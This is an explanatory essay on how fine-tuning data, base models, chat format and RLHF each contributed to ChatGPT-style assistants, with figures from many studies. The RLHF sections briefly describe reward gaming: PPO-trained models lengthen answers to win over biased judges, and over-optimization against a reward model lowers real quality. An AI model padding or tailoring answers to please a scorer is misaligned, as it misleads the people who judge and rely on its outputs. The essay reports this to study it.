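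| Pythia | 300 billion | 34.8 | 23.5% |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 48.6% |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 57.3% |

*From Wang and colleagues, after training on the same data.*

When fine-tuned on the same data, the best base model had more than twice the win rate of the worst. The models are all about the same size, so parameter count can't explain the gap. Longer pretraining is the most likely explanation, though the models were also pretrained on different text. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same data mix, won 56.5% of its comparisons, so doubling the parameters helped about as much as switching from LLaMA to LLaMA-2.

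The choice of data made a larger difference. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA won 3.1% of its comparisons when trained on Flan V2 alone and 62.4% when trained on ShareGPT alone. That is a gap of 3.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 between Pythia and LLaMA-2. The exact ratio means little because it depends on which models and datasets the team included. A much older base model would have widened the gap between base models, and GPT-4's bias toward long answers probably widened the gap between datasets.

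A larger base model did not make up for academic data, at least over the small range from 7 to 13 billion parameters. With Flan V2, the win rate went from 3.1% to 3.2%, a change well within sampling error. Super-NaturalInstructions improved from 2.9% to 4.2% and CoT from 5.0% to 6.0%, but both remained far behind.

The team tested a wider range of model sizes with a mix of four human-written datasets. About 80% of the examples came from the academic datasets, Flan V2 and CoT, and the rest from Dolly and Open Assistant. The win rate rose from 28.7% at 7 billion parameters to 43.4% at 65 billion. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Open Assistant alone reached 51.4%. Adding the academic data and Dolly therefore lowered the win rate more than a nearly tenfold increase in size raised it.

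AlpacaEval may understate what the 65-billion-parameter model gained, since human raters judged it more favorably than its win rate suggested. A larger base model makes fewer mistakes, but a judge comparing two answers may give more weight to how detailed they are than to mistakes.

Newer base models haven't changed the pattern much. Harada and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both much more recent than LLaMA. How much a given dataset helped varied between base models, but the overall tendencies were similar, including the harm from small samples of FLAN's data.

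The base model matters more for explaining why other assistants fell short of ChatGPT. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT won 73.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, fairly close to ChatGPT's 83.6%, but it trailed by more on school math problems (59% to 76%) and programming (56% to 88%). OpenAI's fine-tuning may account for some of this gap, but Wang and colleagues concluded that open models needed better base models as well as better data. Even with ideal fine-tuning, T0 would probably have remained far behind ChatGPT in math and programming, but FLAN's base model was good enough to produce a much better assistant than FLAN.

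## How much did the chat format contribute?

"Chat format" can mean chat markup (special tokens that separate the user's text from the assistant's), conversational data (training examples written as dialogue), or the chat interface (the web page where people typed messages to ChatGPT). ChatGPT had all three, while FLAN and T0 had essentially none.

A model doesn't need a chat format to do better than models tuned on academic tasks. Before OpenAI converted its data into dialogue, its labelers already preferred GPT-3 trained on demonstrations to GPT-3 trained on FLAN or T0 data. The chat format could still have helped ChatGPT improve on InstructGPT or reach more people.

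### Chat markup

When a base model is given the moon request, nothing in the prompt indicates whether an answer or another exercise should come next. Chat markup removes this ambiguity with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the model has learned what usually follows that marker.

Putting academic data into chat markup doesn't produce a good assistant, because what the model writes after the markup depends on the training data. The Tülu study used the same markup for all twelve datasets, and the model trained on Flan V2 still did far worse than the one trained on ShareGPT.

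Chat markup does little for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the Tülu markup with Llama 2 7B and compared the base model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons after a correction for length.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

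A longer prompt can do much more. In December 2021, two months after T0 came out, the AI company Anthropic described an assistant that it had made from a base model without any fine-tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, explain the method:

1. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total.
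2. Software put these conversations in front of the user's message.
3. The model continued the transcript, and the most likely continuation was another reply in the assistant's style.
4. When the model began to write the human's next message, the software stopped it.

The chat format relies on the same tendency that made GPT-3 answer the moon request with more exercises. The model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript in which requests get answers.

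Contractors then asked pairs of these models for help with tasks of their own and chose the better reply, about 6,000 times. They tended to prefer larger models, at least up to 13 billion parameters, and a prompt with one conversation seemed to do worse than one with all 14. But Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt, because these would probably have broken the dialogue format or failed to stop, so the human tests don't measure how much the prompt improved the answers. On about 200 written test items, the prompt did make the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses.

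Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues got good results with a much shorter prompt, called URIAL, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example requests with answers. The example answers include greetings, and two are organized as numbered lists. GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and ChatGPT scored their safety.

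| Version of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with headings that mark the request and the answer | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Base model with plainly written examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Meta's chat model, trained with SFT and RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 247 |

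*From Lin and colleagues.*

The headings serve roughly the same purpose as chat markup, and with headings alone the answers were mediocre. Adding plainly written examples helped only a little. In one of these examples, the answer to a question about types of renewable energy begins "Solar energy, wind energy", a style that Lin and colleagues associate with the Flan Collection and Alpaca. The answers improved much more when Lin and colleagues rewrote the example answers in the style of an assistant and added the description. About a third of that improvement in the average score comes from the safety score, probably because the assistant refuses a harmful request in one of URIAL's three examples.

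URIAL's average was close to that of Meta's chat model, and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it was slightly higher, at 4.74 to 4.67. Lin and colleagues also compared the models one token at a time. Given the same request and the chat model's answer so far, the base model's first choice for the next token matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time. Many of the differences were in words such as "However" and "Thank", which set the tone or structure of an answer. The 77.7% figure makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model is given what the chat model has already written at each step. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point about chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the remaining 5% may still be very hard to get right.

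A later test was less favorable to URIAL. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran it on MT-Bench, the test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 again nearly matched its chat version (7.11 against 7.20), but the 7-billion-parameter one did not (4.83 against 6.53). They also tested GPT-4's base model, which scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.99. Most of that gap came from the second turn, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03.

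Zhao and colleagues found that some of URIAL's success came from the settings that Lin and colleagues used to generate text, which always pick the most probable token after applying a penalty for repetition. With these settings, the base model Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

A prompt doesn't fully replace fine-tuning, especially in longer conversations, but it can get a strong base model to imitate an assistant fairly well. Anthropic's models could do this before there were any ChatGPT transcripts to learn from. Academic instruction tuning apparently did little to bring out this ability.

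### Training on answers alone, or on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning it takes to bring it out. In one experiment, they deleted the requests from LIMA's examples and trained Llama 2 7B on the answers alone. In the notation used earlier for SFT, the loss for each answer $y$ changed from

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad \text{to} \qquad -\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{empty request})$$

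The model was trained without information about which answer belonged to which request. It still won 43.3% of its comparisons with a copy trained on requests and answers together, where 50% would be a tie.

The likely reason is that the base model could already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues used pairs of examples from Alpaca to check whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to the other request. The base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the copy fine-tuned on LIMA did so 77.4% of the time. But the base model gave both answers a low probability compared with other text, such as another exercise. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the model can then produce one that suits the request.

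Zhao and colleagues found much the same with prompts. Mistral 7B scored 6.94 when URIAL's prompt contained only the answers and 6.99 when it contained the full examples. With only the requests, it scored 5.90, below the 6.52 it got with no examples in the same comparison.

The word "assistant" in a role marker might prompt a model to behave like an assistant, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the answers-only experiment with markers that used the letters A and B. The model had a win rate of 41.8% against a copy trained on both requests and answers with the same markers, so the names of the roles seem to matter very little.

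Hewitt and colleagues then tried the opposite kind of restriction, with requests and answers from one narrow task at a time:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate against the copy trained on LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% |
| School math problems with worked solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% |
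| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% |

*Llama 2 7B, from Hewitt and colleagues.*

A model trained only on poems could answer a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. Even three handwritten rules, with no training, reached a win rate of 24.4%. One penalizes tokens that have already appeared in the answer, and another changes the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. The third makes the model more likely to stop as the answer gets longer. After $n$ tokens, it multiplies the weight of the end marker by $e^{15n/250}$, which is about 400 when $n$ is 100. Without this rule, the win rate fell to 10.4%.

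This makes it harder to blame FLAN's shortcomings only on the requests it was trained on. If training on a few hundred poems is enough for a model to give a passable answer about geography, a model doesn't need to train on every kind of request it will receive. The models trained on narrow data were still much worse than the one trained on LIMA, so a good range of requests and answers does help.

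The chess result may be the most relevant to FLAN. The chess-trained model answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the answer very predictable. The start of many FLAN answers is just as predictable, because it is "yes", "no" or one of the listed options.

The variety of FLAN's tasks could have made this worse. The model trained on math problems used their format mainly for requests that resembled them, and answered other requests more or less normally. FLAN and T0 covered dozens of kinds of task, so an ordinary question was more likely to resemble one they had learned to answer in a word. T0++, for example, answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat. The effect of variety is only a conjecture, because Hewitt and colleagues didn't train a model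 on FLAN's data.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to the older base models behind FLAN and T0. Developers now often include instructions and answers in pretraining data, and Meta has not ruled this out for Llama 2. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with OLMo, a base model whose developers had not deliberately included any. Training on answers alone gave a win rate of 43.7%, and training on the narrow tasks other than chess gave 10% to 30%.

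### Conversations as training data

The trainers who wrote both sides of ChatGPT's training conversations could use replies suggested by a model when writing the assistant's side. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. The moon request, for example, would become a user's message, and the labeler's explanation would become the assistant's reply. The rankings for the RLHF stage also came from conversations.

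Jan Leike told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that much of the human feedback for ChatGPT was the same kind used for InstructGPT. Some of it was specific to dialogue, such as what the assistant should do when a request isn't clear. Academic datasets would rarely teach this, because each entry has a fixed answer and a clarifying question would count as a mistake. OpenAI has not published a comparison of ChatGPT with a version trained without the dialogue data, so the effect of that data on ChatGPT is unknown.

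FastChat-T5, a chatbot made from Flan-T5, is the nearest thing to a test of training a FLAN model on conversations. According to LMSYS's *FastChat-T5 Model Card*, its developers trained it on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. They treated each ChatGPT reply as an answer and everything before it as the question, so a conversation with three replies gave three training examples.

LMSYS, the group behind the model, also runs Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

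$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

By June 2023, the site had about 42,000 votes:

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | Arena rating | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not published | OpenAI's own | 70.0 | 1130 | 7.94 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | ShareGPT | 47.1 | 1008 | 6.00 |
| Alpaca-13B | 13 billion | Alpaca | 48.1 | 930 | 4.53 |
| FastChat-T5 | 3 billion | FLAN's data, then ShareGPT | 47.7 | 897 | 3.04 |
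| Dolly-V2-12B | 12 billion | Dolly | 25.7 | 850 | 3.28 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | None | 47.0 | 826 | 2.61 |

*Scores from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).*

These ratings imply that FastChat-T5 would beat LLaMA-13B, a base model more than four times its size, about 60% of the time. It would beat GPT-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, about 21% of the time. So training on conversations could turn a FLAN model into a usable chatbot, but not a very good one.

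Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model trained on similar conversations, has about the same MMLU score as FastChat-T5 but would beat it about 65% of the time. Vicuna's larger size may explain this. FastChat-T5 may also have kept some habits from its academic training. The table can't separate these causes, and it has no rating for Flan-T5, so it doesn't show how much training on conversations improved Flan-T5.

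Even a before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of dialogue, since ShareGPT also has open-ended requests and long answers. Flan-Alpaca shows that a FLAN model can improve without any dialogue. It is a Flan-T5 model further trained on Alpaca, a dataset in which each example is a single request and answer. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11-billion-parameter versions of both models on 200 writing tasks, such as memos, advice and poems, with ChatGPT scoring the results from 1 to 5. Flan-Alpaca scored 3.51 for relevance and 3.46 for coherence, compared with 2.58 and 3.15 for Flan-T5. ChatGPT may have favored Flan-Alpaca somewhat, because another OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers. The extra training lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 43.9 to 23.3.

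Conversations should matter most for follow-up messages, and Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this. URIAL's three examples each contain one request and one answer. Adding a second exchange to each raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second turn from 5.31 to 6.44, but raised Mistral 7B's only from 5.55 to 5.68.

But a model can learn to handle follow-ups without seeing any in its fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on up to 4,000 single-turn examples. When trained on the largest sets, the model scored almost as well on second turns as the developer's own chat version. Conversational data probably made ChatGPT better at long exchanges, but good single-turn data would have produced much of the same improvement.

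### The chat interface

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on it, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that GPT-4 had already finished training, so nobody at the company was very excited about a weaker model. About 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried ChatGPT before its release, and they liked it but didn't rave about it. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the team debated whether to turn it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and thought of chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents.

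InstructGPT had been the default model for OpenAI's paying developers for ten months when ChatGPT was released, so the public's reaction needs explaining. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps also slightly above some quality threshold. In MIT Technology Review, Schulman said that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with the model.

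These are informed opinions, not experimental results. Schulman gave them after the launch, which had surprised him, and "easier to use" could refer to the free web page, the conversations or the fine-tuning. The early testers presumably had a chat window too and weren't especially impressed, which is weak evidence against a large effect from the interface alone. But there were only a few dozen of them, and because they were close to OpenAI's staff, they may have seen similar models before.

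Chatbot Arena offers a better check on whether a chat interface can make up for a model's weaknesses, because every model there has the same interface. The ratings imply that people would prefer LLaMA-13B to GPT-3.5-turbo only about 15% of the time. A chat window would have let many more people try FLAN, but it wouldn't have made them like its answers.

Schulman has also given a reason why chat could have improved the model itself. In Patel's interview *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2024), he recalled that OpenAI had instruction-following models before ChatGPT. He thinks chat was an easier task to define, for both the labelers and the model. Most people have some idea of how a helpful assistant should behave in conversation, while "follow this instruction" leaves more open, especially when the prompt is an unfinished text, such as a partial list of baby names. If this is right,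 ChatGPT's labelers should have agreed with each other more often than the 73% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, but OpenAI has not published a figure for ChatGPT.

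## What did reinforcement learning add?

OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, so RLHF improved the answers. That doesn't show that an assistant needs RLHF, because the SFT model could still be useful. RLHF also combines human comparisons of answers, a reward model that generalizes from them, and an algorithm that trains the language model on the reward model's scores. OpenAI's product history and several later experiments separate the effects of some of these parts.

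### What the training rewards

SFT on the moon prompt rewards only the labeler's own explanation, while a reward model can score any explanation the model writes. RLHF tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

- $x$ is a request from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the model writes. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over both.
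- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model gives it. The logarithm of their ratio is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the SFT model.

If training makes a simple explanation of the moon landing 100 times as likely as it was before, the log-ratio is 4.6. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets $\beta$ to 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23. That is small compared with a one-point gap in reward, which means that about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

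If training ran until nothing more could be gained, the model would give each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A preference that 27% of people don't share would become a near certainty. Developers stop training long before this point. Meta, for example, ran PPO for only 200 to 400 rounds on its Llama 2 chat models and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. But the formula shows why RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, and why a small error in the reward model can do a lot of damage.

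Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) argues that reinforcement learning should beat SFT on open-ended requests. Labelers vary a lot as writers, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns to imitate the bad ones as well as the good. Its best answers are also limited by what the best labelers can write. When labelers compare two answers instead, they disagree less, and they can judge answers better than any they could write themselves. The reward model therefore soon learns to give the worst kinds of answer low scores.

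Meta's researchers also had a practical reason to move from demonstrations to comparisons. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the labelers'. They stopped after 27,540 demonstrations and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

### OpenAI's assistants before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT described RLHF, and many people assumed that the models OpenAI offered to developers had been through the same process. OpenAI later published a "Model index for researchers" that described the training of each model:

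| Model | Base model series | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO with a reward model |

FeedME was OpenAI's name for SFT on human demonstrations and on the model's own answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The AlpacaFarm paper (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) notes that only text-davinci-003 in this series used PPO. That model came out a few days before ChatGPT, so for most of 2022 OpenAI's customers were using instruction-following models trained without reinforcement learning.

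The index contradicted what some careful observers had believed. The pseudonymous researcher Janus had attributed text-davinci-002's habit of giving nearly the same answers to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation, and a commenter there quoted the index. So SFT on highly rated answers can apparently narrow a model's output too. Years later, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accused the company of deliberate deception. One commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT of the paper, but that anyone who didn't read its documentation very carefully could easily have believed it.

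Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base model also changed. Comparing 002 with 003 is better, since both belong to the GPT-3.5 series and Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the switch from FeedME to PPO as the main change. But OpenAI warned in its documentation that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so the two models may have trained on different data. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, judged from side-by-side comparisons that the difference between 002 and 003 was real but modest.

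FeedME was not free of human feedback, either. Suppose a labeler's 7 out of 7 counts as a reward of 1 and any lower rating as 0. The direction in which reinforcement learning should move the parameters is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

Answers with a reward of 0 drop out of the update, and each of the others contributes exactly what it would in SFT. Training on a model's own top-rated answers therefore starts out as a simple form of reinforcement learning. PPO also keeps drawing new answers from the updated model, and the reward model can grade millions of them without a labeler. So text-davinci-002 is good evidence that an assistant doesn't need PPO, but not that demonstrations alone are enough.

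Similarly, Google's LaMDA had no reinforcement learning, but Google used people's ratings to choose which dialogues it trained on and which replies it sent. Anthropic's 2021 prompted model is a cleaner example because it used neither ratings nor fine-tuning, though Anthropic did not compare it with an RLHF-trained assistant.

### AlpacaFarm: seven ways to use the same data

Dubois, Li and colleagues wanted a cheap way for outsiders to study RLHF. They split the Alpaca dataset into parts, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of its requests and answers, and had the resulting SFT model answer another 10,000 requests twice. Crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair. The team then tried several ways of learning from those choices, and crowdworkers compared the results with text-davinci-003 on the instructions that later became AlpacaEval:

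| Method | Win rate over text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then more SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then SFT on answers that the reward model scored highest | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then the reward model picks the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1% |

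*Human judgments, from Dubois and colleagues. The margin of error is about two points.*

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. It added 2.4 in log-odds and PPO added another 0.4, compared with 1.0 for RLHF in OpenAI's experiment. These figures overstate SFT's share, because text-davinci-003, which had itself been trained with RLHF, wrote the training answers.

PPO helped but more demonstrations didn't, which is consistent with Meta's decision to stop collecting demonstrations. How the team used the comparisons also mattered a great deal. Continuing SFT on the preferred answers, the method closest to FeedME, made the model worse. OpenAI's filter was much stricter, though, because it kept only answers rated 7 out of 7, while the preferred answer in a pair could still be bad.

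The best-of-1,024 result helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes 1,024 answers and the reward model chooses one, without any change to the SFT model's parameters. This gave more than half of PPO's gain. It is far too slow for a public chatbot, so PPO can be seen as a way to train the model to write the kind of answer the reward model would choose. DPO did as well as PPO when the team trained and tested both with simulated judges (46.8% each). The comparisons seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm, as long as the algorithm makes good use of them.

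Too much optimization with PPO could also make the model worse. As the reward model's scores rose, the model's win rate with human judges rose for a while and then fell. The team suspects that disagreement among the crowdworkers made the reward model less accurate. When they replaced the crowdworkers with a single, very consistent GPT-4 judge, the decline disappeared.

### How much of the gain is length?

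The answers got much longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list with a sentence or two about each cause.

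Some people would prefer the list, but the first answer is complete and correct. Dubois and colleagues found that both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges favored longer answers. They had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and they think this is why their 7-billion-parameter model narrowly beat it in the human evaluation, 55.1% to 52.9%. On AlpacaEval, which had no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, and the PPO model won 44%.

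These win rates are not corrected for length. In the later study of length bias, asking an Alpaca model for detailed rather than brief answers raised its win rate by 0.38 in log-odds, close to PPO's gain of 0.43 in AlpacaFarm. The judges and reference models differ, so the two gains are similar partly by chance, but most of PPO's gain could plausibly come from length. Length can't explain most of the gain from SFT, which was more than five times as large as PPO's.

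This objection applies less to OpenAI's 73.4% figure because OpenAI warned its labelers about rambling answers. The labelers may have rewarded length anyway, as ChatGPT's trainers later did.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a public base model with 106 billion parameters into an assistant. The model went through SFT on 9 million examples, then reinforcement learning for math, coding, instruction following and tool use, and finally RLHF. The team noticed that answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful, so during RLHF they subtracted a penalty for excessive length from the reward model's score.

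The test was Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests from users of Chatbot Arena, with an AI judge and an early version of GPT-4 as the opponent:

| Type of request | Win rate before RLHF | Win rate after RLHF | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 0.51 |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 0.58 |

*Win rates from Chang and colleagues.*

So RLHF can improve answers even when training discourages long ones. It helped creative writing most, as one would expect if its advantage lies in requests with many good answers. Scores on the math and instruction-following tests that the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. However, the reward model and the AI judge may be biased toward the same style, and no people judged the answers.

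The result was also fragile. An earlier attempt that didn't filter out faulty examples made the model worse at coding and following instructions. Using more varied prompts also did harm, because the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. For follow-up messages, a different kind of reinforcement learning mattered more, in which an AI judge checked answers against explicit criteria. During this instruction-following stage, the score on a test of long conversations rose from 31.1 to 55.8.

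### Llama 2 and the meaning of "RLHF"

Meta's researchers make the strongest claim for RLHF. They write that many of them preferred supervised data when they began the Llama 2 project, but that by the end they thought RLHF was the fundamental reason language models could write better than the people who trained them.

Meta's chat model improved through five rounds of training. By the scores of Meta's own reward models, it overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version was preferred to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters judged it less favorably. On about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Those prompts included no coding or reasoning, the areas where the earlier open models had trailed ChatGPT most.

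In Meta's early rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta used SFT to train it on the answer the reward model scored highest. Meta added PPO only in the last stage. The early method resembled the AlpacaFarm method that gained only 1.4 points. It probably worked better for Meta because labelers compared answers from the newest models every week, which kept the reward model accurate as the answers changed, and because Meta had over a hundred times as many comparisons as AlpacaFarm.

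Each round therefore brought new comparisons and usually new prompts along with more training. The steady progress shows that the whole process worked, but not how the same model would have done if Meta had spent the money on demonstrations. The process also made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta fixed by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds.

By 2024, developers of open models had simplified the process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes recipes such as Tülu 3, which went from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer. People's preferences still shape the model in such a recipe, but reinforcement learning mostly serves other purposes.

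### New kinds of request, and less variety

People ask an assistant for things its developers never thought of, so RLHF could matter most on requests unlike the training data. Kirk and colleagues tested this on two tasks. For summarization, they trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they tested the AlpacaFarm models on new requests in the style of Alpaca, on AlpacaEval, and on requests with several steps that build on each other.

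GPT-4 preferred the RLHF models to the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, and the margin tended to be larger on the less familiar ones. This may be because SFT teaches a model what answers to particular kinds of requests look like, while a reward model learns something about good answers in general. The second task reuses AlpacaFarm's models and an early version of AlpacaEval's judge, so the doubts about length apply here too.

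In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much worse a model trained with RLHF can do on new data than on its $n$ training examples. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes the reward model is a weighted sum of features, and it doesn't compare RLHF with SFT.

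RLHF also made models' answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each model answer 500 requests 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted each other. RLHF made the answers to a single request much more alike. By some measures even answers to different requests became more similar, which suggests the model tended to write in one style whatever the request. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training reduce different kinds of variety, so RLHF isn't the only cause.

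Trading variety for reliability can make sense for an assistant. Most people who ask about the moon landing want one reliable answer and will never see the others the model could have given. Meta found that its RLHF models kept much of their variety on prompts such as "Write a poem" but lost it on factual questions, where variety mostly comes from mistakes. This fits the RLHF objective, because a reward model should score the right capital city much higher than a wrong one but give decent poems similar scores.

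All of this evidence about generalization comes from small models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, observed that nobody had yet comprehensively compared how the benefits of RLHF and SFT change with scale. AlpacaFarm's numbers may therefore not hold for a model the size of GPT-3.5.

### Could RLHF have turned FLAN or T0 into an assistant?

None of these experiments started from a model fine-tuned only on academic tasks. The direct test would apply InstructGPT's RLHF to the GPT-3 model that OpenAI fine-tuned on FLAN data.

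*Llama 2* reports that Meta began supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with Google's Flan 2022 collection, but found that public datasets like it lacked the variety and quality needed for dialogue. The team replaced millions of examples with several thousand new ones, and results "notably improved". This was a judgment about the SFT stage, so it leaves open whether RLHF would have made up the difference. Other researchers trained SteamSHP-XL, a model based on Flan-T5, on comparison data, but to judge answers rather than write them. It picked the answer that Meta's labelers found more helpful 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own reward model.

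The penalty in the RLHF objective for moving away from the original model would probably not keep a FLAN-style model terse. Suppose the model nearly always answers "Is the earth flat?" with one word, and a full explanation would have to become $e^{40}$ times as likely before the model gave it regularly. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty for this change is only 2. Training would favor the explanation if the reward model scored it more than two points higher than the one-word answer, which means that more than about 88% of people would prefer it.

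More seriously, reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. An explanation with a probability near $e^{-40}$ will practically never come up. The model would have to get there in small steps, for instance from "no" to "no, it is round", and the reward model would have to score each step higher than the last. On other requests, the model would sometimes produce longer answers that could be rewarded. In the earlier calculation from Flan V2's end markers, about 4% of answers reached 100 tokens. If the model wrote 16 answers to every request, about half of the requests would get at least one answer of that length.

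A model trained on short answers might not write good long ones. When Zhao and colleagues prevented such a model from ending its answers early, judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. RLHF would probably have made FLAN more talkative and somewhat more helpful, but training on a few thousand demonstrations would have achieved the same result much faster. This may be why developers usually do SFT on assistant-style answers before RLHF.

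### Did RLHF research bring ChatGPT forward?

The size of RLHF's contribution also matters to people who worry that AI is advancing too fast. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer developed much of the method, and if it made ChatGPT possible, they helped start a commercial race. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), two months after ChatGPT's release.

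Christiano argued in a post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worthwhile. In the discussion below the post, Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users and making it easy to try, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. On this view, a version trained only by SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

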